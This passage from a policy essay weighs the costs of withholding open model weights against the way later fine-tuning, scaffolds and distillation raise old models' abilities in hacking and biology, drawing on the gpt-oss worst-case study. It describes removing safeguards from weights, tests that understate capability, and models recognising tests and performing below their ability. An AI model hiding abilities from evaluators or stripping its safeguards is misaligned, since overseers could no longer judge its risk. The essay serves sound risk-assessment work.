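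Dependence on a few companies is one such effect. The letter's signatories warn that customers can get locked in to a single provider, and that a few closed models create single points of failure. Lambert and Xu describe Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly, with open-weight models as the only counterweight. A company that builds its products around one provider's model may find it expensive to switch, and publishing the weights five years later will not produce the rivals that never got started. Open models ease this problem but don't remove it, and Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors say open models are unlikely to reduce the concentration of power among chipmakers.

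Countries can suddenly lose access to models whose weights are not published. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, checking every user's nationality was impractical, so Anthropic disabled both models worldwide, three days after launching Fable 5. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

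An open release is dangerous because it cannot be undone, but this also protects users. People who have already downloaded a model can keep using it even if a company raises its prices or a government tries to cut them off. Tse and colleagues argue that open release lets communities in developing regions study and adapt advanced AI that they would otherwise have no part in shaping. These communities would still need the computers to run it.

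Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the ability that worried officials. The Next Web pointed out that supporters of open weights were making the same marginal-risk argument a month later.

The table below separates what a developer could restore by publishing a withheld model later from what would stay lost.

| Cost of withholding | What a later release restores | What stays lost |
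|---|---|---|
| Research that needs the weights | Researchers can run the experiments | Findings that could have improved models and laws in the meantime |
| Repeating earlier experiments | Possible, if the developer kept the old weights | The chance to correct errors before others relied on them |
| Versions for neglected languages and professions | People can build them | The years in which users went without |
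| Competition | New companies can build on the model | Companies that failed or never started |
| Local control | Users and countries can run their own copies | Skills they did not develop, and harm from earlier interruptions |
| Help during a cyberattack | Defenders have the model for the next attack | Damage from attacks that have already happened |

Most of the harms of withholding weights grow with the length of the delay. If one developer waits six months, researchers mainly lose time, but if every developer withholds its models for ten years, an industry and a generation of researchers could come to depend on a few companies. Withholding a single model does little harm when similar open models exist, so the case against a general ban is stronger than the case for publishing any particular model.

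A rough calculation shows when a delay would be worthwhile. Suppose that publishing a model would bring one unit of benefit a year, and that waiting two years has a 1 percent chance of revealing a danger in time to prevent a catastrophe. Waiting would forgo two units of benefit, so it is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would do more than 2 ÷ 0.01 = 200 units of harm, equal to two centuries of the model's benefits. If the chance is 10 percent, the threshold falls to 20 units.

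A stolen password database would rarely meet either threshold, but a pandemic that killed millions of people could easily exceed both. The delay also has to last long enough for the danger to appear. If the dangerous method appears in the third year, the public will have lost two years of benefits to a two-year wait that didn't prevent any harm.

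## How much later methods have improved models already published

How long a delay would need to last depends on how quickly people find ways to get better results from fixed weights. Researchers have measured this mainly with tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, so any conclusion about weapons or hacking is an inference from those tests.

### Measuring improvement in units of training

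Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed ways of improving a model after its initial training, from better prompts to web browsing. These methods had been tried on different tests, and a ten-point improvement can be small on one test and large on another, so the researchers compared the methods by their compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the training computation to get the same improvement without the method.

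One case began with GPT-J, a fully open model that EleutherAI published in 2021. Two years later, another team fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar, and called the result Toolformer. Toolformer outscored OpenAI's GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, although GPT-3's training had taken about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about 20 times the roughly 1.5 × 10²² used to train GPT-J. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing GPT-J's training computation more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning took only about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 0.1 percent of the original training. Toolformer did not improve significantly on translation, even though it could use a translator, so its gain there was 1, equivalent to no additional training computation.

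The table gives Toolformer and four other methods from the survey.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | From 1 to more than 20, depending on the test | About 0.1% | The same |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
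| A scaffold that tries, tests and revises code | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Writing 100 solutions and having a second model pick one | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | The same |

Most of the methods improved a model as much as using more than five times the training computation would have, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 percent of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. A group without the money to train a leading model could therefore still afford most of these improvements.

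Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are rough. They ran no experiments and instead took results from the papers that introduced each method, where researchers may have chosen tests that favored their own method. Toolformer and GPT-3 also differ in design and training data, so some of the gap between them may have nothing to do with tools. A figure can also be high because extra training barely helps on that test, even if the method is ordinary. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from step-by-step prompting with a different set of models, it was much lower.

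It is also unclear how far the gains from different methods combine. If ten methods were each worth a fivefold increase in training computation and their gains multiplied, together they would be worth an increase of nearly ten million times, which is implausible. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish when several methods serve the same task, but they had too little data to say how fast. They left open whether the total has a ceiling and suggested that developers keep a safety buffer in the meantime. If the ceiling is low, C levels off and the argument about delayed danger fails for many models.

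### The same weights before and after

Since then, several teams have trained the same published weights in different ways, which makes comparison cleaner. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Elicitation Game* that people have brought out latent capabilities in numerous cases, "sometimes long after initial release". One of the best-documented examples is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, which Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned on a thousand worked solutions.

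The Chinese company DeepSeek used the same model in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). It used its own reasoning model, R1, to produce most of a set of 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on the set. In a separate experiment, it trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, without examples from a stronger model. The table compares these results with those of Muennighoff and colleagues. Its score columns cover, in order, the 2024 mathematics competition, 500 other competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

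| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | 2024 competition (%) | 500 problems (%) | Science questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own chat version | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| 1,000 examples from Gemini | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| The same, made to think for longer | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The gains are too large and too consistent to be accidents, even though the competition has only 30 problems, so that each is worth more than three percentage points, and the teams did not all start from the same version of the model. Meta's Llama models also improved. DeepSeek reports that its fine-tuned models all beat the original developers' chat versions. The fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 50.4 percent on the competition, compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o, then one of the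 leading closed models.

The first thousand examples raised Qwen's competition score by 23 points, and DeepSeek's 800,000 raised it by about as much again. The choice of teacher probably mattered more than the number of examples. When Muennighoff and colleagues used all 59,000 examples in their collection, the model did little better than with their chosen thousand. They also list two other models of the same size, each fine-tuned on 17,000 examples. The one that learned from QwQ, an Alibaba model that scores 50.0 percent on the competition, reached 43.3 percent. The one that learned from DeepSeek-R1, which scores 79.8 percent, reached 63.3 percent. So an old model's C(t) can rise again when a better teacher appears, even if more training on the previous teacher's examples would no longer improve it.

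Alibaba's original training data may have included reasoning examples, in which case later fine-tuning only brought out what the models had already learned. DeepSeek tested this possibility with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI introduced o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 competition, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own post-trained version. On the 2025 competition, whose problems did not exist when Alibaba published the weights, the scores were 18.1 and 4.6 percent.

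The same method does not work on every model. DeepSeek's early attempts to use reinforcement learning on two other small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, brought no meaningful improvement, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Reinforcement learning started to help at 32 billion weights and above. Making a model think for longer also has limits. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off after they had stopped the model from ending its reasoning six times, and that doing so too often sent it into loops.

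These results suggest that C(t) rises in steps. A new kind of method improves old weights a great deal within months, and further work with the same method adds less. The earlier worked example assumed a steady eight points a year for simplicity, but a developer who extrapolated from a year with little improvement could badly underestimate the next year's gain. There is less evidence about gains long after release, because teams worked on Qwen2.5-32B within months of its release and GPT-J had been public for only two years.

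### How little it takes

Improving a published model can take little extra training because much of the ability is already in the weights. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, tested this by letting fine-tuning change only a few randomly chosen weights. Changing 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and changing thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. In a model with 8 billion weights, 10,000 is about one in a million. That few weights cannot hold much new material, so the model must already have had most of what it needed for the task.

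The pattern held for models of different sizes and families, including reasoning models. However, the experiment compares small changes with ordinary full fine-tuning, just one of today's methods, so it doesn't show how much a future method could add. It also requires examples of the task to train on.

*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper, applies excess description length to the same question. In many cases, a few bits of information from a single example were enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance, while teaching a comparable ability from scratch took orders of magnitude more information. An attacker who needs an ability the model lacks would therefore have to find or create a lot of training material, which is hard in a field where experts keep the details to themselves.

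Some of the quick gains are less impressive than they look. Donoway and colleagues show that a model's score can rise sharply at the start of fine-tuning just because the model learns the format in which to give its answers, without becoming more capable.

### Reasoning grows more than knowledge

Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 shows which abilities respond to post-training. DeepSeek made both models from the same base weights. V3 is an ordinary chat model, and R1 had extensive reinforcement learning to reason at length.

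| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 mathematics competition (%) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| Programming contests (percentile among human contestants) | 58.7 | 96.3 |
| Fixing faults in real software (%) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| Doctoral-level science questions (%) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| Multiple-choice questions across academic subjects (%) | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| Short factual questions in English (%) | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| Short factual questions in Chinese (%) | 68.0 | 63.7 |

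The competition score doubled, while the scores on short factual questions rose by five points in English and fell by four in Chinese. The small rise on the academic questions means little, because V3 was already near the top. But V3 got three quarters of the English factual questions wrong, so it had plenty of room to improve, and R1 still missed most of them. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem from principles it knows, but not a fact such as somebody's date of birth.

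Longer thinking has the same limitation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports tests of 14 reasoning models on questions that depend on knowledge, where extra thinking was not effective. For some of the models, thinking was extended by appending "Wait", the method that had raised Qwen's mathematics score.

### Ceilings across seven thousand models

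Single cases may be exceptional, but *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, by Hanlin Zhang, Jikai Jin and two colleagues, compiles the scores of about 7,000 models and model versions from 2022 to March 2026. Many people had fine-tuned these from a much smaller number of base models. For each of six tests, Zhang and colleagues plotted the scores against the computation used to pre-train the base model. They then fitted a rising curve that 98 percent of models should fall below, and used it as the ceiling on what post-training achieves at each level of pre-training. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test across academic subjects, the ceiling for a base model trained with 10²⁴ operations was 56 percent.

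To test whether the ceilings move, the researchers divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and counted how many models in the next period exceeded it. If the ceiling had not moved, about 2 percent would have done so. The share stayed within two percentage points of that on four tests, which were a set of graduate-level science questions, a collection of varied reasoning puzzles, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, and MMLU-Pro. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, more models exceeded the earlier curve than expected, and the ceiling kept rising. The same happened to a lesser extent on a test of following instructions.

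This comparison does not isolate what happened to old weights, because each period brought new base models, and a ceiling may rise because developers have become better at pre-training. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked separately at models that appeared after the leaderboard closed in March 2025, grouping them by whether their base models were already on it or were new. Outside mathematics, the old ceilings held for both groups, so another year of fine-tuning old base models did not noticeably raise the best results on those tests. In mathematics, the rise came mainly from models with a lot of pre-training, and smaller models showed little sign of a general improvement.

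In the same work, the estimated ceiling for models with 13 billion weights rose even more between the earliest and latest dates in the data, from 3 to 94 percent in mathematics and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. This calculation holds only the number of weights constant. It includes models that developers pre-trained from scratch in later years, so it does not show that fine-tuning could raise a 2023 model's mathematics score by 91 points.

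The stable ceilings are the best evidence so far that C can level off, but they have two weaknesses. They don't fit neatly with the contrast between reasoning and knowledge, since two of the four stable tests consist of reasoning problems. They also don't fit well with the results for Qwen2.5-32B, whose score on doctoral-level science questions rose from 49 to 62 percent. The way the models were tested may explain both. If a model has to answer straight away, training it to reason at length can do little for its score.

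The other weakness is that a line with 2 percent of models above it falls below the most anyone can achieve. Zhang and colleagues chose it because the best score is often a fluke or a sign that somebody trained on the test. One version of a small Llama model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48 percent in mathematics when the next best version of the same model scored 8 percent. They reason that other people soon reproduce a method that really works, which then moves the whole line. That makes sense for someone choosing a model to build a product on, but C(t) is the most that anyone can get out of the weights, and a single capable group that kept its method secret would barely show up in these data.

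Zhang and colleagues also found that the amount of computation used in pre-training predicts a model's performance after post-training better than the model's earlier scores do. On the stories test, large models outperformed small ones only after post-training.

### Scaffolds written by stronger models

All of these ceilings apply to a model working mostly alone. A scaffold can take over part of the work, and strong models can now write scaffolds for weak ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various models try to improve OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-mini without training it. The small model had to answer questions about what characters in a story or a household believe and want. Each builder model received 195 sample questions with answers and could write any software around the small model. The researchers then tested the result on the full set of 3,900 questions.

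GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49 percent on its own. With a scaffold it averaged 76 percent over 57 runs, and 91 percent in the best one. It improved in every run, and with many of the scaffolds it outscored the full-sized GPT-5.4, which scored 62 percent unaided. Scaffolds written by better models helped more. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 68 percent with scaffolds it wrote itself and 88 percent with those written by GPT-5.5. Scaffolds also improved when the model writing them used more reasoning. With scaffolds from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, the small model scored 71 percent when Opus was at its lowest reasoning setting and 86 percent when it was at its highest.

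GPT-5.4-mini is a hosted model, but the method only requires sending it requests, so it would work just as well on downloaded weights. C(t) could therefore rise with every new generation of models, even if nobody fine-tunes the old one again. Someone misusing the model might not need a builder willing to help with a crime, since a scaffold for searching, remembering and checking work looks harmless.

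There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the gains. On one of the four question sets, the best scaffolds used rules that gave the answers away and solved it almost entirely with ordinary code. The builder had done the reasoning, and the old model added very little. The scaffolds also helped less when the model was already good. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 76 to 87 percent on average but got slightly worse on two of the four sets. The experiment also covers only one kind of puzzle, for which Qian and colleagues could supply correct answers. Someone building a scaffold for making a weapon would have far fewer solved examples to test it on.

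### What this implies for hacking and biological weapons

Later methods have made published models substantially better at reasoning, programming and using tools, often at little cost. They have added much less to what the models know. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how far further training could improve the model's abilities in biology and hacking. But most of the evidence about dangerous abilities is indirect, and what it implies about a particular harm depends on which abilities that harm requires.

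Hacking draws heavily on the abilities that later methods improve. It also suits reinforcement learning, because a computer can check automatically whether an attack on a test system succeeded. DeepSeek trained its models to reason this way, by rewarding correct mathematical answers and code that passed its tests, and it stresses that the method depends on a reliable reward. A model that is mediocre at hacking when it is released could therefore become much better at it, though the programming results suggest caution about how much better. R1 overtook most human contestants in programming contests but fixed only seven percentage points more of the faults in real software, and breaking into a company's network is more like fixing real software than competing in a contest.

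Biological weapons depend more on knowledge, including practical details that few people have written down. A thousand worked mathematics problems will not teach a model how to grow a dangerous virus. Laboratory experiments can also take weeks, so nobody can reward a model for millions of successful attempts as DeepSeek did with mathematics. On this evidence, C should rise more slowly in biology than in hacking.

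Users can supply some of the knowledge that a model's weights lack. Toolformer beat a model trained with 20 times as much compute on factual questions, among others, because it could look things up. Better reasoning can also help a user connect scattered papers or work out why an experiment failed. Davidson and colleagues suggested that people could also train a model to judge instructions for biological experiments, which would partly replace the missing laboratory results. People could also train an older model directly on a stronger model's answers, if the stronger model provided them.

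The limit also offers no protection if the model learned the dangerous material in pre-training. A large model trained on much of the scientific literature may already contain most of the knowledge it needs, and look harmless in a test only because it reasons poorly. Among models that look harmless in biology on release day, such a model is one of the most likely to become dangerous later, because new methods have improved reasoning more than any other ability.

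## Can testing before release predict what will be extracted later?

A developer who suspects that a model has hidden abilities can try to bring them out before publishing the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025, and described the results in unusual detail. Those weights have been public for more than a year, so the study is a useful case for judging how far ahead such testing can predict what others will extract.

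### OpenAI's worst-case study

Developers of open-weight models had mostly tested the version they planned to release, often by counting how many dangerous requests it refused. But an attacker who has the weights can alter the model first. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and hacking, then measured how dangerous it had become. They wanted to know whether the altered model would surpass models people could already use, and how much capability stronger elicitation could add.

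They assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing. This attacker can train an existing model a good deal further but cannot build one of the same quality from scratch.

OpenAI calls its danger level "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both fields, so Wallace and colleagues used o3 as the main comparison for gpt-oss. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows the results for the specially trained versions of gpt-oss.

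| Test | Compared with o3 | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about creating biological threats | Worse | Better than experts, who scored about 20%; the released model scored 0 because it refused |
| Obscure practical knowledge of biology | One point better | Below 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Below 54%, a strong expert's score |
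| Finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Below 36%, a strong expert's score |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Slightly better than the released model, but within the margin of error |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | The same, 0% | No improvement |

The biology scores rose partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access.

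In hacking, gpt-oss had never refused the test tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Wallace and colleagues tried several additional methods, none of which added more than four percentage points. They also estimated what an attacker could achieve by trying again and again, using this formula:

share of challenges solved after *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* reflects how much a new attempt differs from earlier ones. Attempts are independent when *α* is 1, but when it is smaller, the model tends to repeat its mistakes and extra attempts help less. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional-level set. That might be practical for someone searching public source code for flaws, but hundreds of attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

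OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High capability level in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing it would add a little biological risk beyond that already posed by existing open models. They had not given those models the same special training, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more exceptional than it was.

However, gpt-oss may not have been far from the danger level. In July 2025, OpenAI had already begun treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

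### What such a test can bound

The study estimates C(0), the most anyone could get out of the weights on release day, by reporting what one strong team achieved with the methods available that month. Another team might have achieved more. In the gpt-oss model card, a document published with the model, OpenAI describes the model's hacking scores as likely "lower bounds" because better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially.

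Even so, the study was more informative than ordinary testing because OpenAI used its most effective internal training methods, which most outsiders did not have. The results may therefore have covered what the public could do with the model for some months after the release, until outsiders caught up.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why their results may have fallen short even of the best possible in 2025. Their training data were small and patchy, with 264 hacking challenges but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, although other researchers had got better results by dividing a task among several agents. They also did no further pre-training, which might have restored some of the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out.

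Gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses. It misjudged time limits, had trouble with its tools, made poor use of hints and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues cite these failures to explain why special hacking training helped so little. But people building ordinary office and programming agents are trying hard to fix the same weaknesses. A scaffold that keeps a model on task could raise its hacking score without containing anything about hacking. The low score would be more reassuring if it came from missing knowledge.

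A developer can learn even less from the zeros on the simulated networks. Since o3 also scored zero, the test could not show how close either model was to succeeding. A model could also score zero by chance. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation, and a model with a true success rate of 9.5 percent would still fail all 30 about 5 percent of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). Counting how many steps of an attack a model completes would reveal progress long before its first full success.

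OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. The non-profit evaluator METR (2025) made 17 of the 22. It considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth partly addressed. OpenAI declined another reviewer suggestion, to use stronger scaffolds in all its tests, because it expected little further gain.

The review was narrow. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its text. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an unpublished draft.

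METR's remaining concern was the danger thresholds. OpenAI said it had set them internally before testing, but it would not share them or the reasoning behind them, so outsiders cannot tell how large the safety margin was.

METR also points out that OpenAI left better-funded groups out of the study. A biology start-up, for example, might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publish the new weights. A criminal could then start from a much stronger model without paying for the retraining.

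### What people have got out of gpt-oss since

The best check on OpenAI's conclusion would be to rerun its tests on the same weights with 2026 methods, but nobody appears to have published such a retest. The closest substitutes are two experiments by Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, on flaws that became public after OpenAI released gpt-oss.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, including a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave several small or open models the relevant pieces of code. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, but only gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole OpenBSD problem. It also told the flawed FreeBSD code from the repaired version in every trial. However, on a much easier exercise,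 it wrongly judged a harmless piece of code to be vulnerable.

In Fort's *System Over Model*, the models had to find flaws in whole files with the help of a new scanner. gpt-oss-120b found the FreeBSD flaw in all three trials and raised no false alarm about the repaired version. It also found a previously unreported flaw in four out of four trials.

OpenAI published the weights before these flaws became public, so the model could not have learned the answers from the announcements. However, the results do not show that C has risen. In the first experiment, gpt-oss needed only one request and no tools, and anyone could have tried the same thing on release day. More likely, the model already had an ability that OpenAI's tests did not measure. Finding a flaw is also much easier than breaking into a computer. Fort stresses that the first experiment did not show that open models can discover such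 a flaw and turn it into a working attack on their own. There were few trials. AISLE also has a commercial interest in Fort's conclusion that the system around a model matters more than the model.

Experiments on other open models give more reason to doubt that training a model to hack can add only a few points. *CyberFactory* (2026) reports that specialised training raised a Qwen 3.5 model from 29.6 to 58.1 percent on CyberGym, which tests models on flaws in real open-source software. Another open model, GLM-5.2, solved 46.5 percent of the tasks in 15 minutes each with a written guide to analysing flaws, and 43.3 percent in an hour each without it. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that training raised a smaller Qwen model's score by less, from 21 to 28 percent, and describes performance on hacking challenges as highly sensitive to how a model is post-trained.

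These results suggest that OpenAI's small gains may have come from its data and methods as much as from any limit in the weights. They come from newer models and different tests, however, so the 28-point gain can't simply be added to gpt-oss's score. A developer that tries one approach and sees little improvement has learned more about that approach than about what the model can do.

### Why tests understate what a model can do

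A model that refuses a task in testing can appear unable to do it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 scored zero on a set of hacking challenges because it refused in all 117 attempts before doing anything. That score reflects the model's safeguards and gives almost no information about its skill. An open-weight model's safeguards may not last, so its developer also needs to know what the model can do without them.

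In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured the safety gap, which is the difference between a model's effective dangerous capability with safeguards and without them. They estimated this capability by multiplying the share of test questions on hazardous subjects that the model answers correctly by the share of dangerous requests that it agrees to answer. They tested Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with half a billion to 405 billion weights.

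Suppose a small model answers 40 percent of the questions correctly and a large one answers 70 percent. With safeguards, both agree to 10 percent of dangerous requests, so they score 4 and 7 percent. Without safeguards, both agree to 90 percent, so they score 36 and 63 percent. Removing the safeguards raises the small model's score by 32 points and the large one's by 56, even though their safeguards are equally good.

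Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in the real models, where the safety gap grew with model size. The two guarded models in the example look almost equally harmless, so testing only the guarded version underestimates the danger most for the model that is more dangerous without its safeguards. At the time, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for dangerous abilities with the safeguards removed.

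Their measure is rough. The knowledge questions are harmless and multiple-choice, with four options each, so a model that guesses gets about a quarter of them right. Multiplying the averages also assumes that a model is equally knowledgeable about the requests it accepts and those it refuses. The gap measures only what safeguards hide on the day of the test.

Testers also limit how much work a model may do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allows 2.5 million tokens per task in one set of hacking tests, so that results remain comparable over time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this cap and a simple scaffold make models look weaker than they are. In its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models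 on Cyber?*, AISI's tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from each one.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, for example by refusing more often or performing below its ability. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models in the Llama, Gemma and Phi families were better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on standard tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. A model that recognises a test may not be hiding anything, but if recognition improves with size, testers will find it harder to rule out hidden abilities in the largest models, which worry them most.

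Some errors make a model look stronger than it is. METR notes that an early version of one of OpenAI's biology tests overestimated performance. Scoring rules can also change a result greatly. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks 11.3 hours long if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours long if it counted as success. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure.

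Completing a dangerous task in a test shows that a model is capable of it, but failing does not show that it is incapable, because the cause may be the safeguards, the scaffold or the testers rather than the model. James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang also reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 extensively and still could not confidently rule out that it might help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

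### Extrapolating from past improvement

If tests cannot reveal what later methods will add, a developer might estimate it from past gains, but such estimates can quickly go out of date, as recently happened with hacking. AISI rates each hacking task by how long it would take a human expert, and tracks the longest tasks that the best models complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year.

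The February estimate looked fairly solid because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend. The narrow range showed that the estimate depended little on any single past model, but it could not account for a later change of pace.

The private firm Lyptus Research also found faster growth in recent years. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the firm's estimates that these capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. A forecast based on the longer record would have underestimated recent growth, despite using more data.

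Also, these trends describe new models, which benefit from better pre-training as well as better methods, so the trends are more useful for forecasting B(t) than C(t). An old model gets only part of this improvement, in uneven steps, and nobody has measured that part regularly.

METR has checked a forecast about AI risk against later evidence. After testing GPT-5, it predicted that small further improvements were unlikely to make such models dangerous by automating AI research or spreading copies of themselves. METR later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and concluded that it was indeed a low-risk, incremental improvement. It estimated that the model could complete half of tasks that take a person 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, even though METR was measuring an existing model. A forecast of what people will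 get out of the same weights in three years should have a wider range.

### What a forecast with an error range would need

To forecast what will be extracted later, researchers would need a record of how much old models have improved. They could take twenty open-weight models and repeat the same tests on each every year, using the best prompts, scaffolds, training methods and teacher models then available. They would have to keep the questions private, or people might later train models on the answers. The tests would also need a wide enough range of difficulty to keep models from scoring 0 or 100 percent, since those scores don't show how far a model is from the next level.

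Suppose one of the twenty models gains more than 20 points within three years, enough to reach the danger level in the earlier worked example. The estimated risk for a similar new release is then 1 in 20, or 5 percent, but with so few models, the true risk could be as high as about 22 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. This calculation also assumes that the models are independent. A single discovery could improve all twenty at once, so following twenty models through the same three years may provide little more evidence about rare breakthroughs than following one.

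A forecast also has to specify which attackers it covers. Zhang proposes describing possible attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. A lone amateur with a month would get different results from the same weights than a funded group with three years. The developer might forecast a gain of 5 to 15 points for OpenAI's assumed attacker, and 5 to 30 for a group that can also afford further pre-training. If the danger level is 20 points above the model's current score, only the second range reaches it.

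Finally, the forecaster would need to publish the danger level and the range in advance, then count how often the results fall inside the range. Ranges described as 90 percent certain should contain the result about nine times in ten. Three-year forecasts take at least three years to check, and by then the methods that produced the record may no longer be relevant. Developers could learn sooner from forecasts of six months or a year, but they would learn little about the later period, when the weights are still public and the testers have moved on to newer models.

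## Do newer models make an old release unimportant?

A developer may not need to forecast what people will get out of its model in three years. If someone else publishes a stronger model in the meantime, people who want to misuse a model will probably choose that one, and the old model's hidden abilities will hardly matter. In the notation of the earlier example, B reaches the danger level before C does. For most releases, this is the best reason to think the argument about delayed danger fails.

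A newer model has already reduced the importance of Llama-3-405B, the release that Nesov worried about. Meta published it in July 2024, and by February 2025 anyone with enough computing power could have tried Muennighoff and colleagues' cheap fine-tuning method on it. But DeepSeek had published R1 in January, and R1 already reasoned well and cost less to run. A proponent of the argument has conceded that this made Llama's untapped potential less important, but added that if DeepSeek had kept R1 private, Llama-3-405B would have become the most capable open-weight reasoning model more than half a year after its release. Whether an old model's hidden abilities matter therefore depends on what other developers publish later.

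### When newer releases stop

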